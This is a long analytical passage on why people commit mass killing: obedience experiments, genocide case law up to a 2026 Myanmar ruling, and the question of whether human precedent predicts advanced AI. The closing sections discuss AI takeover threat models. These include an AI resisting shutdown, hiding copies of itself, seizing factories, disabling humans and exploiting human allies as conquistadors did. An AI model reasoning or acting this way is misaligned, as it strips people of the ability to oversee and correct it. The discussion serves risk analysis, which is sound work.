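|---|---|
| The volunteer hears the man's protests | Two-thirds |
| The volunteer also sees him | 40% |
| The volunteer has to force his hand onto a metal plate | 30% |
| Someone else gives the shocks and the volunteer only assists | Nearly all |
| Other apparent volunteers refuse to go on | 10% |

Milgram concluded that people readily hand over responsibility to an authority. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that the volunteers continued because they identified with the scientist and thought the research worthwhile. In a partial repetition of the experiment that Jerry Burger published in 2009, the scientist told reluctant volunteers, as a last resort, that they had no choice and must go on, and everyone who heard this refused. This would be surprising if people simply obeyed orders, but not if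 they wanted to help with something they believed in.

On either account, the volunteers did not want the man to suffer. The experiments therefore show that people will inflict harm they do not want, but they are weak evidence of how many would kill. Trapp's men knew they were killing people, whereas the scientist had assured the volunteers that the shocks would do no permanent damage, and some volunteers suspected the shocks were fake.

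### Hostile and instrumental aggression

Psychologists have traditionally divided aggression into two kinds. Hostile aggression is angry and impulsive, and aims to hurt the victim. Instrumental aggression is planned, and the harm is a means to something else, such as money. Bushman and Anderson argued in 2001 for abandoning this division, both because motives can be mixed and because it ties together two separate questions, whether someone acts on impulse and what he ultimately wants. For example, a man may plan revenge for years, and a practised robber may hit someone without thinking.

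Whether a mass killing was planned and what its leaders wanted are separate questions. The old division between hostile and instrumental aggression would class the Holocaust as instrumental simply because it was carefully planned, whatever its leaders wanted. Bushman and Anderson suggest distinguishing immediate goals from ultimate ones. All aggressors intend harm as an immediate goal, but their ultimate goals differ, and one act can serve several. This preserves the distinction between killing as a means and killing as an end.

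A person's goals can also change. One of the battalion's officers, Lieutenant Gnade, hurried his men away from Minsk so they would not have to take part in a shooting. Browning describes how Gnade later came to enjoy killing. By then some of his motives came from the campaign itself, so they cannot explain why it began.

### What leaders tell their followers

Saucier and Akers (2018), in *Democidal Thinking*, collected statements, mostly by leaders, from 20 mass killings since the French Revolution and found 20 themes that each appeared in at least half the cases. The most common included dehumanisation, talk of purity and of enemies within, and the belief that a group's members all share the same fixed nature. At least half the cases included a claim that the speaker's own people faced annihilation. Hatred did not appear as a separate theme in most cases.

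For comparison, they examined four leaders who gained power over former enemies and did not massacre them, including Nelson Mandela and George Washington. These leaders used very little of this language. But leaders known for reconciliation are an easy comparison. A harder test would be how often the same themes appear in the speeches of wartime leaders who hate their enemies but do not commit mass murder. Leaders also say such things to win support, so the themes are uncertain evidence of what the leaders themselves want.

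### The need for many participants

Goldhagen estimates that half a million Germans may have taken part in the murder of the Jews. Leaders who need so many people have to give them reasons to help, and different people respond to different reasons. This is partly why human campaigns have such mixed motives, and why removing one motive, such as the chance to loot, may reduce the number of killers without stopping the killing.

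Leaders need helpers, which limits what they can do, though often not by much. If a fifth of a battalion of 500 refuses to shoot, 400 men are still left to do it. Leaders can also make taking part easier to bear. After Józefów, the battalion mostly forced Jews onto trains to Treblinka, where others killed them, and the men felt much less responsible.

Refusal is much more dangerous to leaders when it spreads. Nine in ten of Milgram's volunteers stopped when the people beside them did. Browning notes that Nazi commanders tolerated individuals who would not shoot but court-martialled men who urged others to refuse, which suggests they understood this danger. An agent that needed no human followers would not face it. Even Hitler needed them, and he sometimes had to consider what Germans would accept. In August 1941, after Bishop Galen publicly condemned the murder of disabled people, Hitler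 halted the programme that was gassing them, but doctors and nurses went on killing patients less conspicuously, with drugs and starvation.

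## Court judgments: inferring intent from conduct

Judges in genocide cases have the same problem as the historians who studied Reserve Police Battalion 101, because the people who know why a killing happened often have strong reasons to hide it. Judges have responded with explicit rules for inferring intent from conduct. But intent is different from motive, so a conviction for genocide reveals less about motive than many people assume.

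### The words "as such"

Under the Genocide Convention, killing is genocide only if the killers intend to destroy a protected group "as such". They must aim at the group itself and choose victims because of their membership in it. A pilot who kills thousands of a country's citizens while bombing its port does not necessarily have this intent.

The words "as such" in the Genocide Convention's definition of genocide were a compromise about motive. In 1948 a draft of the convention covered only destruction "on grounds of" the victims' origin, religion or political opinion. Britain wanted to remove this list because killers could escape punishment by claiming some other motive. New Zealand's delegate worried that without the list people might call the bombing of cities genocide. Venezuela proposed replacing the list with "as such", and the delegates accepted this without agreeing on what it meant.

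The jurist J. L. Brierly read the words narrowly. In a 1949 passage that Moses quotes, he predicted that they would exclude "many, probably most, of the famous massacres and persecutions of history". He thought that most killers had mixed motives and that many saw their victims as "enemies in war or rebels against a government".

Later judges read them more broadly. In 2004 the appeal judges of the United Nations tribunal for Rwanda upheld the conviction of Eliézer Niyitegeka, a former information minister. They held that killers must choose victims because they belong to the group, but that this need not be the only reason. A truth commission in Guatemala had reasoned similarly in 1999. It concluded that the army committed acts of genocide against Maya communities in the early 1980s as part of its war against the guerrillas, whom it believed those communities supported. If the commission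 was right, the army set out to destroy these communities as a means of winning the war.

### Personal motives and the Jelisić case

In May 1992 Goran Jelisić, a young Bosnian Serb, murdered Muslim prisoners at the Luka camp in Brčko. He called himself "the Serb Adolf" and boasted that he had to kill twenty or thirty people before he could drink his morning coffee. He pleaded guilty to thirteen killings, and the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia sentenced him to 40 years in prison for war crimes and crimes against humanity. But the trial judges acquitted him of genocide because he seemed to pick victims at random and let some prisoners go, which suggested to them that he was a disturbed man killing without a clear aim of destroying a group.

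In 2001 the appeal judges ruled that the trial judges had been wrong to acquit him, because the evidence could have supported a conviction. But they declined to order a new trial, so no court ever convicted him of genocide. They also explained that a personal motive for genocide, such as money, political advantage or power, does not rule out an intent to destroy the group. Settlers who exterminate a people only to get its land can therefore be guilty of genocide.

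The trial judgment shows that the reverse is also possible. Jelisić said he hated Muslims and seems to have enjoyed killing them, so his motive was probably more terminal than that of most people who take part in mass killing, but the trial judges did not find that he intended to destroy the group.

### The only reasonable inference

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) decides disputes between states, so it has to infer the intent of a government or army from the actions of many people. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), it held that a pattern of conduct proves genocidal intent only if the pattern could not point to anything else. In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), it clarified that genocidal intent must be "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn" from the acts.

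Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, separates this rule from two other issues. The first is how sure the judges must be. The ICJ requires "fully conclusive" evidence, but judges can be certain that soldiers burned a village and still see two reasonable explanations for why they did it. The second is whether intent means aiming to destroy the group or only knowing that its destruction will result. Judges don't need to infer intent from a pattern of conduct if there is convincing evidence of a general plan to destroy the group.

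#### Srebrenica

Bosnia accused Serbia of committing genocide throughout the war of 1992–95. The International Court of Justice accepted that massive killings had occurred in many towns and detention camps, but it found genocidal intent only at Srebrenica.

The Bosnian Serb army captured Srebrenica, a town under United Nations protection, on 11 July 1995. It sent about 25,000 women, children and old people by bus to territory held by the Bosnian government. Over the following days it killed between 7,000 and 8,000 men and boys, most of them prisoners.

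A wish to expel the men does not explain these killings, since the army could have put them on buses too. A wish to weaken the enemy's forces explains the killings only in part, because the victims included boys, old men and prisoners who could no longer fight. Richard Butler, a military analyst who testified for the prosecution at the trial of General Radislav Krstić, said that thousands of live prisoners would have been an excellent bargaining chip.

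Krstić's lawyers argued that an army that wanted to destroy the group would not have spared the women and children. The tribunal's judges answered that the killers must have known the community could not re-establish itself without its men, and that they may have spared the others because the world was watching. The ICJ relied heavily on the tribunal's findings and concluded that the Bosnian Serb leaders did not form the intent to destroy the group until about 12 or 13 July, after the town fell. It held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide and punish the perpetrators, but not for committing it.

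The judges who tried Krstić also found that Serb leaders wanted the area because it separated territories they hoped to join into a single state. So destroying the community served a territorial goal, at least in part. The court did not have to decide whether the killers would still have wanted the men dead if they had already controlled the land.

#### Croatia in 1991

In the second half of 1991, the Yugoslav army and Serb militias attacked Croatian towns and villages in areas that Serb leaders claimed. The ICJ accepted that they had killed, tortured and raped many Croats, but decided that the intent to destroy was not the only reasonable explanation. The attackers might instead have wanted to drive the Croats out to make the population almost entirely Serb. The court had already said in 2007 that this aim is not genocidal in itself.

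The judges looked at what the attackers did with the Croats they captured. After taking the town of Vukovar in November 1991, Serb forces shot about 200 people they had removed from its hospital. But they moved thousands of others out of the area or imprisoned them, and later exchanged many of the prisoners. The judges' reasoning is similar to the substitution test, since the attackers could get rid of people without killing them and usually did.

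The judges also compared the number of deaths with the size of the group. Croatia claimed that 12,500 Croats had died, which was less than 1 per cent of the 1.7 to 1.8 million Croats living in the regions in question. This comparison is weaker evidence because many of the inhabitants lived in places the attackers never captured, so we cannot tell what the attackers would have done to them.

### The Myanmar judgment of November 2026

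The Gambia sued Myanmar in 2019 over its army's treatment of the Rohingya. Several states that intervened in the case urged the judges not to make genocidal intent almost impossible to prove. At the hearings in January 2026, The Gambia's justice minister said the Rohingya had been "targeted for destruction" (Arab News, *Rohingya ‘targeted for destruction’ by Myanmar, Gambia tells ICJ*, 2026). Myanmar denied intending to destroy or deport them.

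On 19 November 2026 the judges ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide in 2017. It was the first time the court had found a state responsible for committing genocide. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide to the judgment, reports the court's findings that Myanmar's forces killed at least 10,000 people and destroyed all or part of about 392 villages, and that more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. Myanmar said it was fighting an armed group that had attacked police and army posts. The judges accepted that these attacks had happened, but found many features of the army's response inconsistent with counter-insurgency.

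About seventy people fled for each person killed, and that ratio alone fits an expulsion quite well. The majority also considered other evidence. The contents list of the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) includes discriminatory laws, hate speech, sexual violence, attacks on children, the settlement of other people where Rohingya villages had stood, and attacks on people who were already fleeing. The attacks on people fleeing are hard to explain if the soldiers only wanted the Rohingya to leave, though soldiers might also shoot at refugees to make sure they never return.

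The six dissenting judges had no doubt that the army had committed serious abuses. But they thought forced displacement and collective punishment were both reasonable explanations for the abuses, so The Gambia had not met the test. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic writes in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the majority kept the strict test but assessed the evidence much more flexibly than in the earlier cases. He partly agrees with the dissenters that this undermines the test in practice, but considers the majority's approach legitimate on the whole.

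Klamberg (2026) reports in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that all the judges agreed genocidal intent need not be the only intent. An army can try to defeat rebels and destroy a people at the same time. Another explanation for the army's conduct therefore defeats the claim of genocidal intent only if the evidence supports that explanation and it rules out an intent to destroy. Klamberg argues that courts need a clear method for checking both conditions.

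The majority may also have broadened what counts as destruction. Michael Becker, a former legal officer at the court, says in Anadolu's *Myanmar genocide ruling offers ‘blueprint’ for South Africa’s case against Israel* (2026) that destruction can include preventing a group from continuing to exist as a group, as well as physically destroying its members. If so, a finding of genocide is weaker evidence that the perpetrators wanted every member dead. Cohen and Shany (2026) object in *Gambia v. Myanmar* that the court's approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

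Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair, AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026) reports, but it cannot appeal.

### South Africa v. Israel

South Africa sued Israel in December 2023 over its military campaign in Gaza, and the ICJ has not yet decided whether Israel committed genocide. In January 2024 the court ordered Israel to prevent genocidal acts, after finding that at least some of the rights South Africa wanted to protect were plausible. Plausibility is a much lower standard than the only-reasonable-inference test. Israel submitted its written defence in March 2026. South Africa has until November 2027 to reply, and Israel then has until May 2029 to respond.

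The written arguments are confidential, according to allAfrica's *Israel Has Until 2029 to Answer South Africa's Genocide Case* (2026), but both sides have explained their positions in public. At the hearings in January 2024, South Africa argued that Israel's conduct and its officials' statements showed genocidal intent. Israel answered that it was fighting Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that attacked it on 7 October 2023, and that many of the quoted statements did not reflect its policy. South Africa says self-defence cannot justify genocide, while Israel says its operations comply with international law.

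South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said the Myanmar ruling was of "great significance" to this case, according to The Straits Times' *Myanmar genocide judgment may bolster Gaza case against Israel* (2026). The same report quotes a think tank funded by pro-Israeli groups, which said the ruling had lowered the threshold for proving intent. Becker thinks the ruling offers South Africa guidance on evidence, but he warns that the two cases differ greatly in their facts. In a second post for EJIL: Talk!, Milanovic points out that most of the Rohingya victims were already in the army's power, whereas most deaths in Gaza resulted from the fighting.

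### Moses on hatred and permanent security

Moses objects to treating genocide as a special crime. He argues that lawyers and scholars have modelled genocide on the Holocaust and come to see it as a crime of hatred, in which killers attack people for who they are and not for anything they have done. A state can then avoid the charge by saying it killed for strategic reasons. But Moses thinks the pursuit of permanent security drives both genocide and the bombing of cities. He asks what difference it makes to civilians whether their killers' intent is genocidal or military.

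One reply is that destroying a group is a distinct wrong, whatever the motive. In 1946 the United Nations General Assembly described genocide as denying "the right of existence of entire human groups". If killers destroy a people, the survivors lose their community and perhaps their language and religion. Murdering the same number of people from many different groups would be just as terrible for the victims but would not do this further harm.

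Moses describes public attitudes better than he describes the law. Courts don't require hatred for a finding of genocide, and the Myanmar ruling confirms that a state cannot escape one just by showing that it also had a military aim. Judges do not always punish genocide more severely than other crimes. Krstić received 35 years for aiding genocide, while Jelisić, who was not convicted of genocide, received 40.

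But the reply does not answer all of Moses's objection. It does not explain why the convention protects religious groups and not political ones. It also does not address civilian deaths in attacks on military targets, which commanders may foresee and the laws of war often permit.

### What a strict test misses

Suppose ten armies leave behind the same evidence, but six intended to destroy a group and four intended only to expel it. A court that accepts the more likely explanation will find genocide in all ten cases and be wrong in four. If the court instead requires genocidal intent to be the only reasonable inference from the evidence, it will find genocide in none and miss six. Courts have good reason to use the stricter standard, because a false finding of genocide is a grave injustice. But a historian or forecaster should not treat the ten rejected claims as proof of innocence, since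 the chance of genocidal intent in each case is still 60 per cent.

The strict test is especially likely to miss cases where the killers had several aims. An army that wants to expel most of a people and destroy the rest will leave plenty of evidence of expulsion, which its lawyers can use to explain everything it did. Judges can now accept that both aims existed, but they must still be convinced that expulsion does not explain all the killing.

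## Whether human precedent can predict a different kind of agent

The killers in the historical record were all human, but the powerful agent that people now most want to predict is advanced AI. Some treat human conquests and massacres as precedents for what it would do, while others think an AI system would differ so much from a conqueror that we can learn little from the comparison.

### Reference classes and the outside view

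One way to forecast is to find similar past cases, called a reference class, and see how often the outcome happened in them. Psychologists call this the outside view, while forecasting from the details of the new case is called the inside view. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. They said they had finished earlier essays one day before the deadline too, so they would have predicted better from their record than from their plans.

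Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), argues for using this method on AI. Research on forecasting suggests that the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it. People are also bad at judging very small probabilities without something to compare them with. He also argues that theories about AI often make claims about intelligent agents in general. If instrumental convergence is true, for example, intelligent animals should also seek resources and try to preserve themselves, so we can check the theory against existing animals.

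Teaching the outside view has some experimental support. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a randomised trial of a one-hour training course for volunteers forecasting world events. The course improved their accuracy modestly, but it also covered probability and common biases, so the trial can't show how much the outside view contributed.

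The main difficulty is choosing the reference class. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach pointed out in 1949, in a passage quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), that one event can belong to many reference classes, which give it different probabilities. The arrival of a very powerful AI counts as the introduction of a new technology, and no technology has wiped out humanity. It also counts as the arrival of a more capable competitor, which has often gone badly for those already there.

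Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called arguments over which past cases to compare AI with "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). One opponent had dismissed predictions of an intelligence explosion because they resembled religious predictions of a coming new world, which had supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson instead compared AI to the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and estimated that the economy would next start doubling every week or two. Yudkowsky replied that he could just as well compare AI to the origin of life and conclude that anyone who expected things to go on roughly as before would look foolish.

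Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for student essays because the past cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other, and much the same forces produce the result each time. He thought that self-improving AI failed this condition, and that people were using the phrase "outside view" to rule out further argument about how such an AI would work. Hanson answered that he had never tried to end the discussion. He thought Yudkowsky's reasoning relied on concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", and that Yudkowsky should show how well these concepts had worked in past predictions.

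Both criticisms seem right. Human conquests differ too much from each other to form a single reference class. Someone who takes the Herero war as the precedent will expect extermination, while someone who takes Mongol rule in northern China will expect heavy taxes. But an argument about how a new kind of mind would work can also go wrong at any step, and past cases are one of the few checks on it. Freitas-Groff suggests starting the discussion with reference classes instead of ending it with them. He adds that comparing several classes at least shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

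The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that human extinction caused by AI has no usable reference class, so any forecast of its probability is mostly intuition. They say that animal extinctions, for instance, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This is a strong objection to using history to estimate the overall risk, but a weaker one to using it to predict how an agent that already had overwhelming power would treat the weak.

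Even for that question, we have few independent cases and the records are biased. Historians write far more about conquests that ended in massacre than about those in which little happened, so a list of famous cases will make massacre look more common than it was. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports similar worries about the nuclear precedents that people use for AI policy, citing work by Zaidi and Dafoe.

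### An attempt to put numbers on the risk

Freitas-Groff used six reference classes. One, the power of governments and corporations over individuals, only helped him estimate how much of the world's resources AI might control. He used the other five to estimate the chance of human extinction within fifty years of superhuman AI's arrival.

| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
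|---|---|---|---|
| Species that die out after a more capable species arrives | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Harm from AI systems up to 2023 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

He concluded that a reasonable starting estimate for AI causing human extinction by 2070 was anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The average was about 4 per cent or 0.03 per cent, depending on which kind of average he used. His estimates of the share of human resources that AI would control were much higher, from 5 to 60 per cent. He called the exercise rough and did not want it treated as the final word. It is also dated, since the AI systems of early 2023 were far weaker than today's.

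The estimate of risk from past inventions depends heavily on how finely we divide them up. Because no invention has yet killed everyone, the estimate uses a standard formula for events that have never happened, which here divides one half by one more than the number of past inventions. If we count seven threatening inventions, the risk from the next one is about 6 per cent. If we divide the same inventions into eighty, it is about 0.6 per cent.

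The species class matters most. If a forecaster gives equal weight to its average of 6.7 per cent and to the 0.005 per cent for known extinction threats, and ignores everything else, the result is about 3.4 per cent, nearly all of it from the species class. Freitas-Groff says that we should worry more about AI the more we rely on what humans have done to other animals.

The figures within that class vary just as widely, depending on whether AI is compared with humans, great apes or primates in general. According to a study he uses, about half of the species of large animals died out soon after humans reached them. If AI is like humans, that suggests a risk of 50 per cent. But other great apes are intelligent too, and as far as he knows they have not caused any extinctions. Dividing the human figure among eight species of great ape gives 6 per cent, and dividing it among 450 species of primate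 gives 0.1 per cent.

People hardly ever wanted these species to disappear. Early hunters killed large animals for meat and may not have known that a species was dying out. Later extinctions often happened because people cleared forests for farms or brought rats to islands. One exception is the thylacine, a marsupial predator that Tasmania's government paid people to kill because farmers blamed it for attacks on sheep. In general, though, people killed individual animals for food or as a side effect of other activities, and the loss of the species was incidental. Freitas-Groff describes the common pattern as a species using an ecosystem "without regard to neighboring species".

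His highest numbers are therefore evidence about indifference, and almost no evidence about how often the powerful want the weak dead. None of his classes consists of conquests or mass killings of humans by other humans. If we used those, we would also have to allow for people's ability to talk to the newcomers, work for them and make agreements with them, which the dying species lacked.

### What the conquistadors show

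In 2020, Kokotajlo, a forecaster then at the research group AI Impacts, used human conquest to answer a different question, whether a small force could take over a large region without an enormous technological advantage. He described three cases from the early sixteenth century.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and two years later conquered the Aztec capital, a city of more than 200,000 people. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually commanding about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized important ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, although some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. All three had much to learn about the places they attacked and faced serious opposition from their own side. Kokotajlo attributed their success to somewhat better technology combined with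 more experience of this kind of diplomacy and war. He concluded that a small AI takeover was less implausible than people sometimes thought, but stressed that he was not a historian and that the cases proved nothing about AI.

Readers objected that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. Smallpox killed huge numbers of people in the Aztec and Inca empires, and it probably helped cause the civil war the Incas were fighting when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso. He also pointed out that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and then fled the city, and that it killed Cortés's local allies as well. He thought disease at most created chaos that a small force could exploit.

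This reply works better for Mexico than for Peru. Pizarro's men would still have been heavily outnumbered even if an epidemic had destroyed nine-tenths of the Inca empire's strength. But a state that has lost many of its leaders and is fighting a civil war may be unable to use its remaining strength. Afonso is also a weaker precedent than he looks, because he took ports and did not try to rule the empires behind them. Cortés made his final assault with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors, so his case is better evidence that an outsider can exploit divisions than that 500 men can defeat an empire. That may still be worrying, since an AI could also win human allies.

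None of this is evidence about motive. Cortés and Pizarro wanted gold and labor, while Afonso wanted to control trade. Even with the same abilities, they would have treated the people they defeated differently.

James Miller uses the same three conquests, along with many other cases, in *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026). He argues that human preferences would stop mattering to a superintelligent AI, even one that was not hostile, because humans could no longer enforce them. His examples include the British colonisation of Australia, where settlers gave little weight to what Aboriginal people wanted. The cases show that this kind of pattern can cause serious harm, but they can't show how often it does, because Miller chose cases in which it already had.

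### What may not carry over from human killers

Chimpanzees sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups when the risk to themselves is low. Some researchers think humans evolved a similar tendency, while others think war is purely cultural. An AI system has no such evolutionary history, which makes it less likely to kill out of hatred for another group. But evolution also gave most people compassion, guilt and a wish for others' approval.

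The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that a superintelligent AI would lack these restraints unless someone worked out how to build them in. He thinks an AI can achieve impressive things in only two ways. It can imitate skilled people, in which case it will probably pick up their restraint, or it can search for whatever actions bring about a desired result. A search for ways to make a person happy, for example, might lead the AI to drug them by force. Byrnes expects superintelligence to depend on search because he thinks imitation cannot go far enough beyond what people already know. One reader replied that an AI trained first by imitation might keep humanlike goals as developers added more search-based training. It might also keep some human hatreds, since people write about those too. If the reader is wrong and the AI keeps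 neither humanlike goals nor human hatreds, it will be more likely to let people die, though less likely to want them dead.

Fear of retaliation has saved lives, including those of Jewish soldiers from Western armies in German prison camps. Without that fear, killing becomes more likely. But fear also drove much of the killing that leaders justified as self-defence, and an agent that nobody could harm would not have that motive. The risk of such killing may therefore be highest while an AI is becoming powerful but people can still shut it down.

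Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) examines that period by applying a bargaining model, like the one for settlers and tribes, to AI systems about as powerful as humanity. In such a model, a rapid shift in power can prevent a deal that both sides would prefer to war. Suppose humans and an AI both want resources worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. Humans would have a 70 per cent chance of winning this year but only a 20 per cent chance next year. Fighting now is therefore worth 60 to them. Fighting next year will be worth 70 to the AI, so it will then have no reason to leave humans more than 30. The AI can promise humans 60 today, but they have no reason to believe it will keep the promise, so they may attack while they are still likely to win.

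Goldstein also thinks an AI and humans would struggle to agree on limits once a war began. Human armies can agree to spare each other's cities and civilians because both sides have them. An AI may have neither, and so have nothing of its own to protect by sparing ours. He does not apply the model to AI systems vastly stronger than humans. People who step on an ant-hill do not bargain with the ants, because they lose almost nothing in a conflict with them.

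An AI that controlled enough machines would not need human followers, who might refuse to kill. Not needing them makes killing more likely, though perhaps not by much, because human leaders have usually found enough willing people. Followers' private motives for killing, such as loot and promotion, would also be absent. For a while, an AI might still need people to act for it. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which one human faction takes advice from AI systems. By the time that faction wins, the AI systems have become the real rulers.

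The need for labour protected the taxpayers of northern China and, belatedly, the Soviet prisoners of war. Like Wolfe's settlers, an AI whose robots could run power stations and chip factories would not need local workers, so it would have less reason to keep people alive. But it would also have no reason to work people to death, the way Leopold's officials did. Not needing human labour would make an AI dangerous mainly if people were in the way of something it wanted.

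No human ruler has had the power to reach everyone on Earth, and an agent that did could kill far more people. But weakness is also a reason to kill. The Mongols terrorised cities partly because they could not garrison them all, and armies have massacred villagers because they could not tell which of them were guerrillas. A much stronger agent might be able to disarm or move people with little effort instead.

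For the invented ruler who wanted a valley, killing the inhabitants took 40 units and expelling them took 55, so he would have had to value their lives at more than 15 to choose expulsion. If he were a hundred times as efficient, the figures would be 0.40 and 0.55, and he would choose expulsion if he valued their lives at just 0.2. A ruler who cared nothing for them would still kill them to save 0.15. The inhabitants would lose the valley whether he killed or expelled them. Great power therefore makes even slight preferences decisive, and these could include a wish to see the inhabitants dead as well as concern for them.

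### Whether power or values did the damage

Althaus and his colleagues reached a similar conclusion in replying to the reader who blamed mass killing on imbalances of power. They argued that a superintelligent AI's advantage might be almost unlimited, so the crucial question would be what the AI, or whoever controlled it, valued. The reader answered that values can change, and that nobody knows how to guarantee that a benevolent agent will stay benevolent. People would need power over the agent to correct it against its will, so the reader wanted to keep power spread out, whatever the strongest agent valued.

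The record partly supports each side. The German army had almost complete power over both its French and Soviet prisoners but treated them very differently. Germany was shorter of food by the time it captured the Soviets, but its leaders also valued Soviet lives much less. The survival of Jewish soldiers from Western armies is evidence for the other side, because the regime hated Jews whatever uniform they wore.

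In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers whether human honesty and helpfulness depend on a balance of power that would not exist between people and a superintelligence. People may behave well partly because others can punish or reward them. If so, an AI that copied human values could behave well while people could correct it and badly once they no longer could.

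As long as power can be spread, spreading it seems to protect the weak better than relying on an AI's values, because it does not require anyone to know what those values are. Once one agent is stronger than everyone else combined, the safety of the weak depends only on that agent's values.

### How far the human record should move a forecast

If an AI may not share human hatreds, a forecast of its behavior should give less weight to cases in which people killed because they wanted their victims dead. An example with invented numbers illustrates how much less.

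Suppose a forecaster thinks that powerful human groups exterminate a weak group as an end in itself in either 20 per cent or 2 per cent of cases. She considers both rates equally likely, so her initial estimate is 11 per cent. She then examines ten cases, chosen without knowing how they ended, and finds two such exterminations. The chance of finding exactly two is about 30 per cent if the higher rate is correct and 1.5 per cent if the lower one is. She should now consider the higher rate about twenty times as likely as the lower one, which raises her estimate for humans to 19 per cent.

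She now has to forecast how a new agent will behave. If it shares the relevant human psychology, she expects it to behave as humans do. If it does not, she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it will want to exterminate people for its own reasons, and the human record does not change that estimate.

| Chance that the agent shares the human psychology | Forecast before studying history | Forecast afterwards |
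|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11% | 19% |
| 50% | 6% | 10% |
| 10% | 2% | 2.8% |
| 0% | 1% | 1% |

If the forecaster thinks the agent has only a one in ten chance of sharing our psychology, even strong evidence about humans moves her forecast by less than one percentage point. She would learn more by studying the agent. Her forecast would move even less if she had picked her ten cases from a list of famous atrocities, because she would then expect to find exterminations whichever rate was correct.

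These forecasts cover only killing as an end in itself. Suppose she also thinks that an agent with human psychology has a 10 per cent chance of exterminating people as a means to something else or through indifference, and that an agent without human compassion has a 30 per cent chance. The total risk is then 29 per cent (19 plus 10) for an agent certain to share our psychology and 31 per cent (1 plus 30) for one certain not to. With these numbers, learning that an AI did not share our psychology would greatly change her view of why it might kill us, but would barely change her estimate of how likely it was to do so.

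## What writers on AI risk predict from each kind of motive

Most writers who expect advanced AI to kill large numbers of people think it will do so in pursuit of some other goal, either because killing them helps it reach that goal or because it does not care enough to avoid killing them, and not out of hatred. Others worry more about hateful people who may one day have an obedient AI to act for them.

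### Why different goals lead to the same means

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI system with almost any goal would try to protect itself, acquire resources and keep its goals from changing, unless its designers took precautions. One of his examples was a chess-playing robot, which would try to avoid being switched off even if nobody had programmed it to protect itself, because it could work out that it would win no more games once it was off.

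The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea under the name instrumental convergence. He calls an instrumental goal convergent if reaching it would help agents with many different final goals, in many situations. His list includes self-preservation, stable goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so we can't assume that a very intelligent AI would come to value human life.

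Instrumental convergence is not enough to predict killing. American settlers wanted land, but for a long time they bought much of it because war was expensive. Predicting that an AI would kill also requires assuming that it would be too strong to need to bargain and would place little or no value on people's lives.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue for both in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the book's online supplement, they imagine a new superintelligent AI with a huge number of strange preferences, none of which it could best satisfy by keeping today's humans alive and free. It would hide copies of itself, build factories that it controlled, and take away people's ability to interfere, for example by using nuclear weapons. It would also stop people from building a second superintelligence, which might destroy it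 or force it to share the universe's resources. Several AIs that had already agreed to share would have the same reason to keep newcomers out.

They say such an AI would be overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone, but add in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* that they don't mean the book's title to express complete certainty.

### Deaths as a means and deaths as a side effect

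Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs used the world's resources without caring about people, "we tend to die as a side effect". In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he imagines an AI that causes such incidental deaths by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, so that the Earth freezes. He also thinks an AI might kill people for an instrumental reason, to stop them building a rival, because that would be easier than watching them for ever. Leaders who killed children in case they grew up to take revenge reasoned similarly.

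Soares also expects an AI to burn living things for energy. This case is as hard to classify as that of the commander who seizes a town's last grain. The AI would want the energy and not the deaths, but it could not burn living things without killing them.

The AI's motive affects what might save people. If their deaths were only a side effect, even a slight concern for human life could lead the AI to prevent them, provided that took almost no effort or resources. An AI that feared people would build a rival would need another reliable way to stop them before it would spare them.

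*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies ways that AI might kill everyone by whether anybody intended to kill and, if so, who. In the scenario where nobody intended it, machines gradually take over the economy and cover farmland with solar panels because this is more profitable than growing food. Most people starve, though the machines also kill those who rebel.

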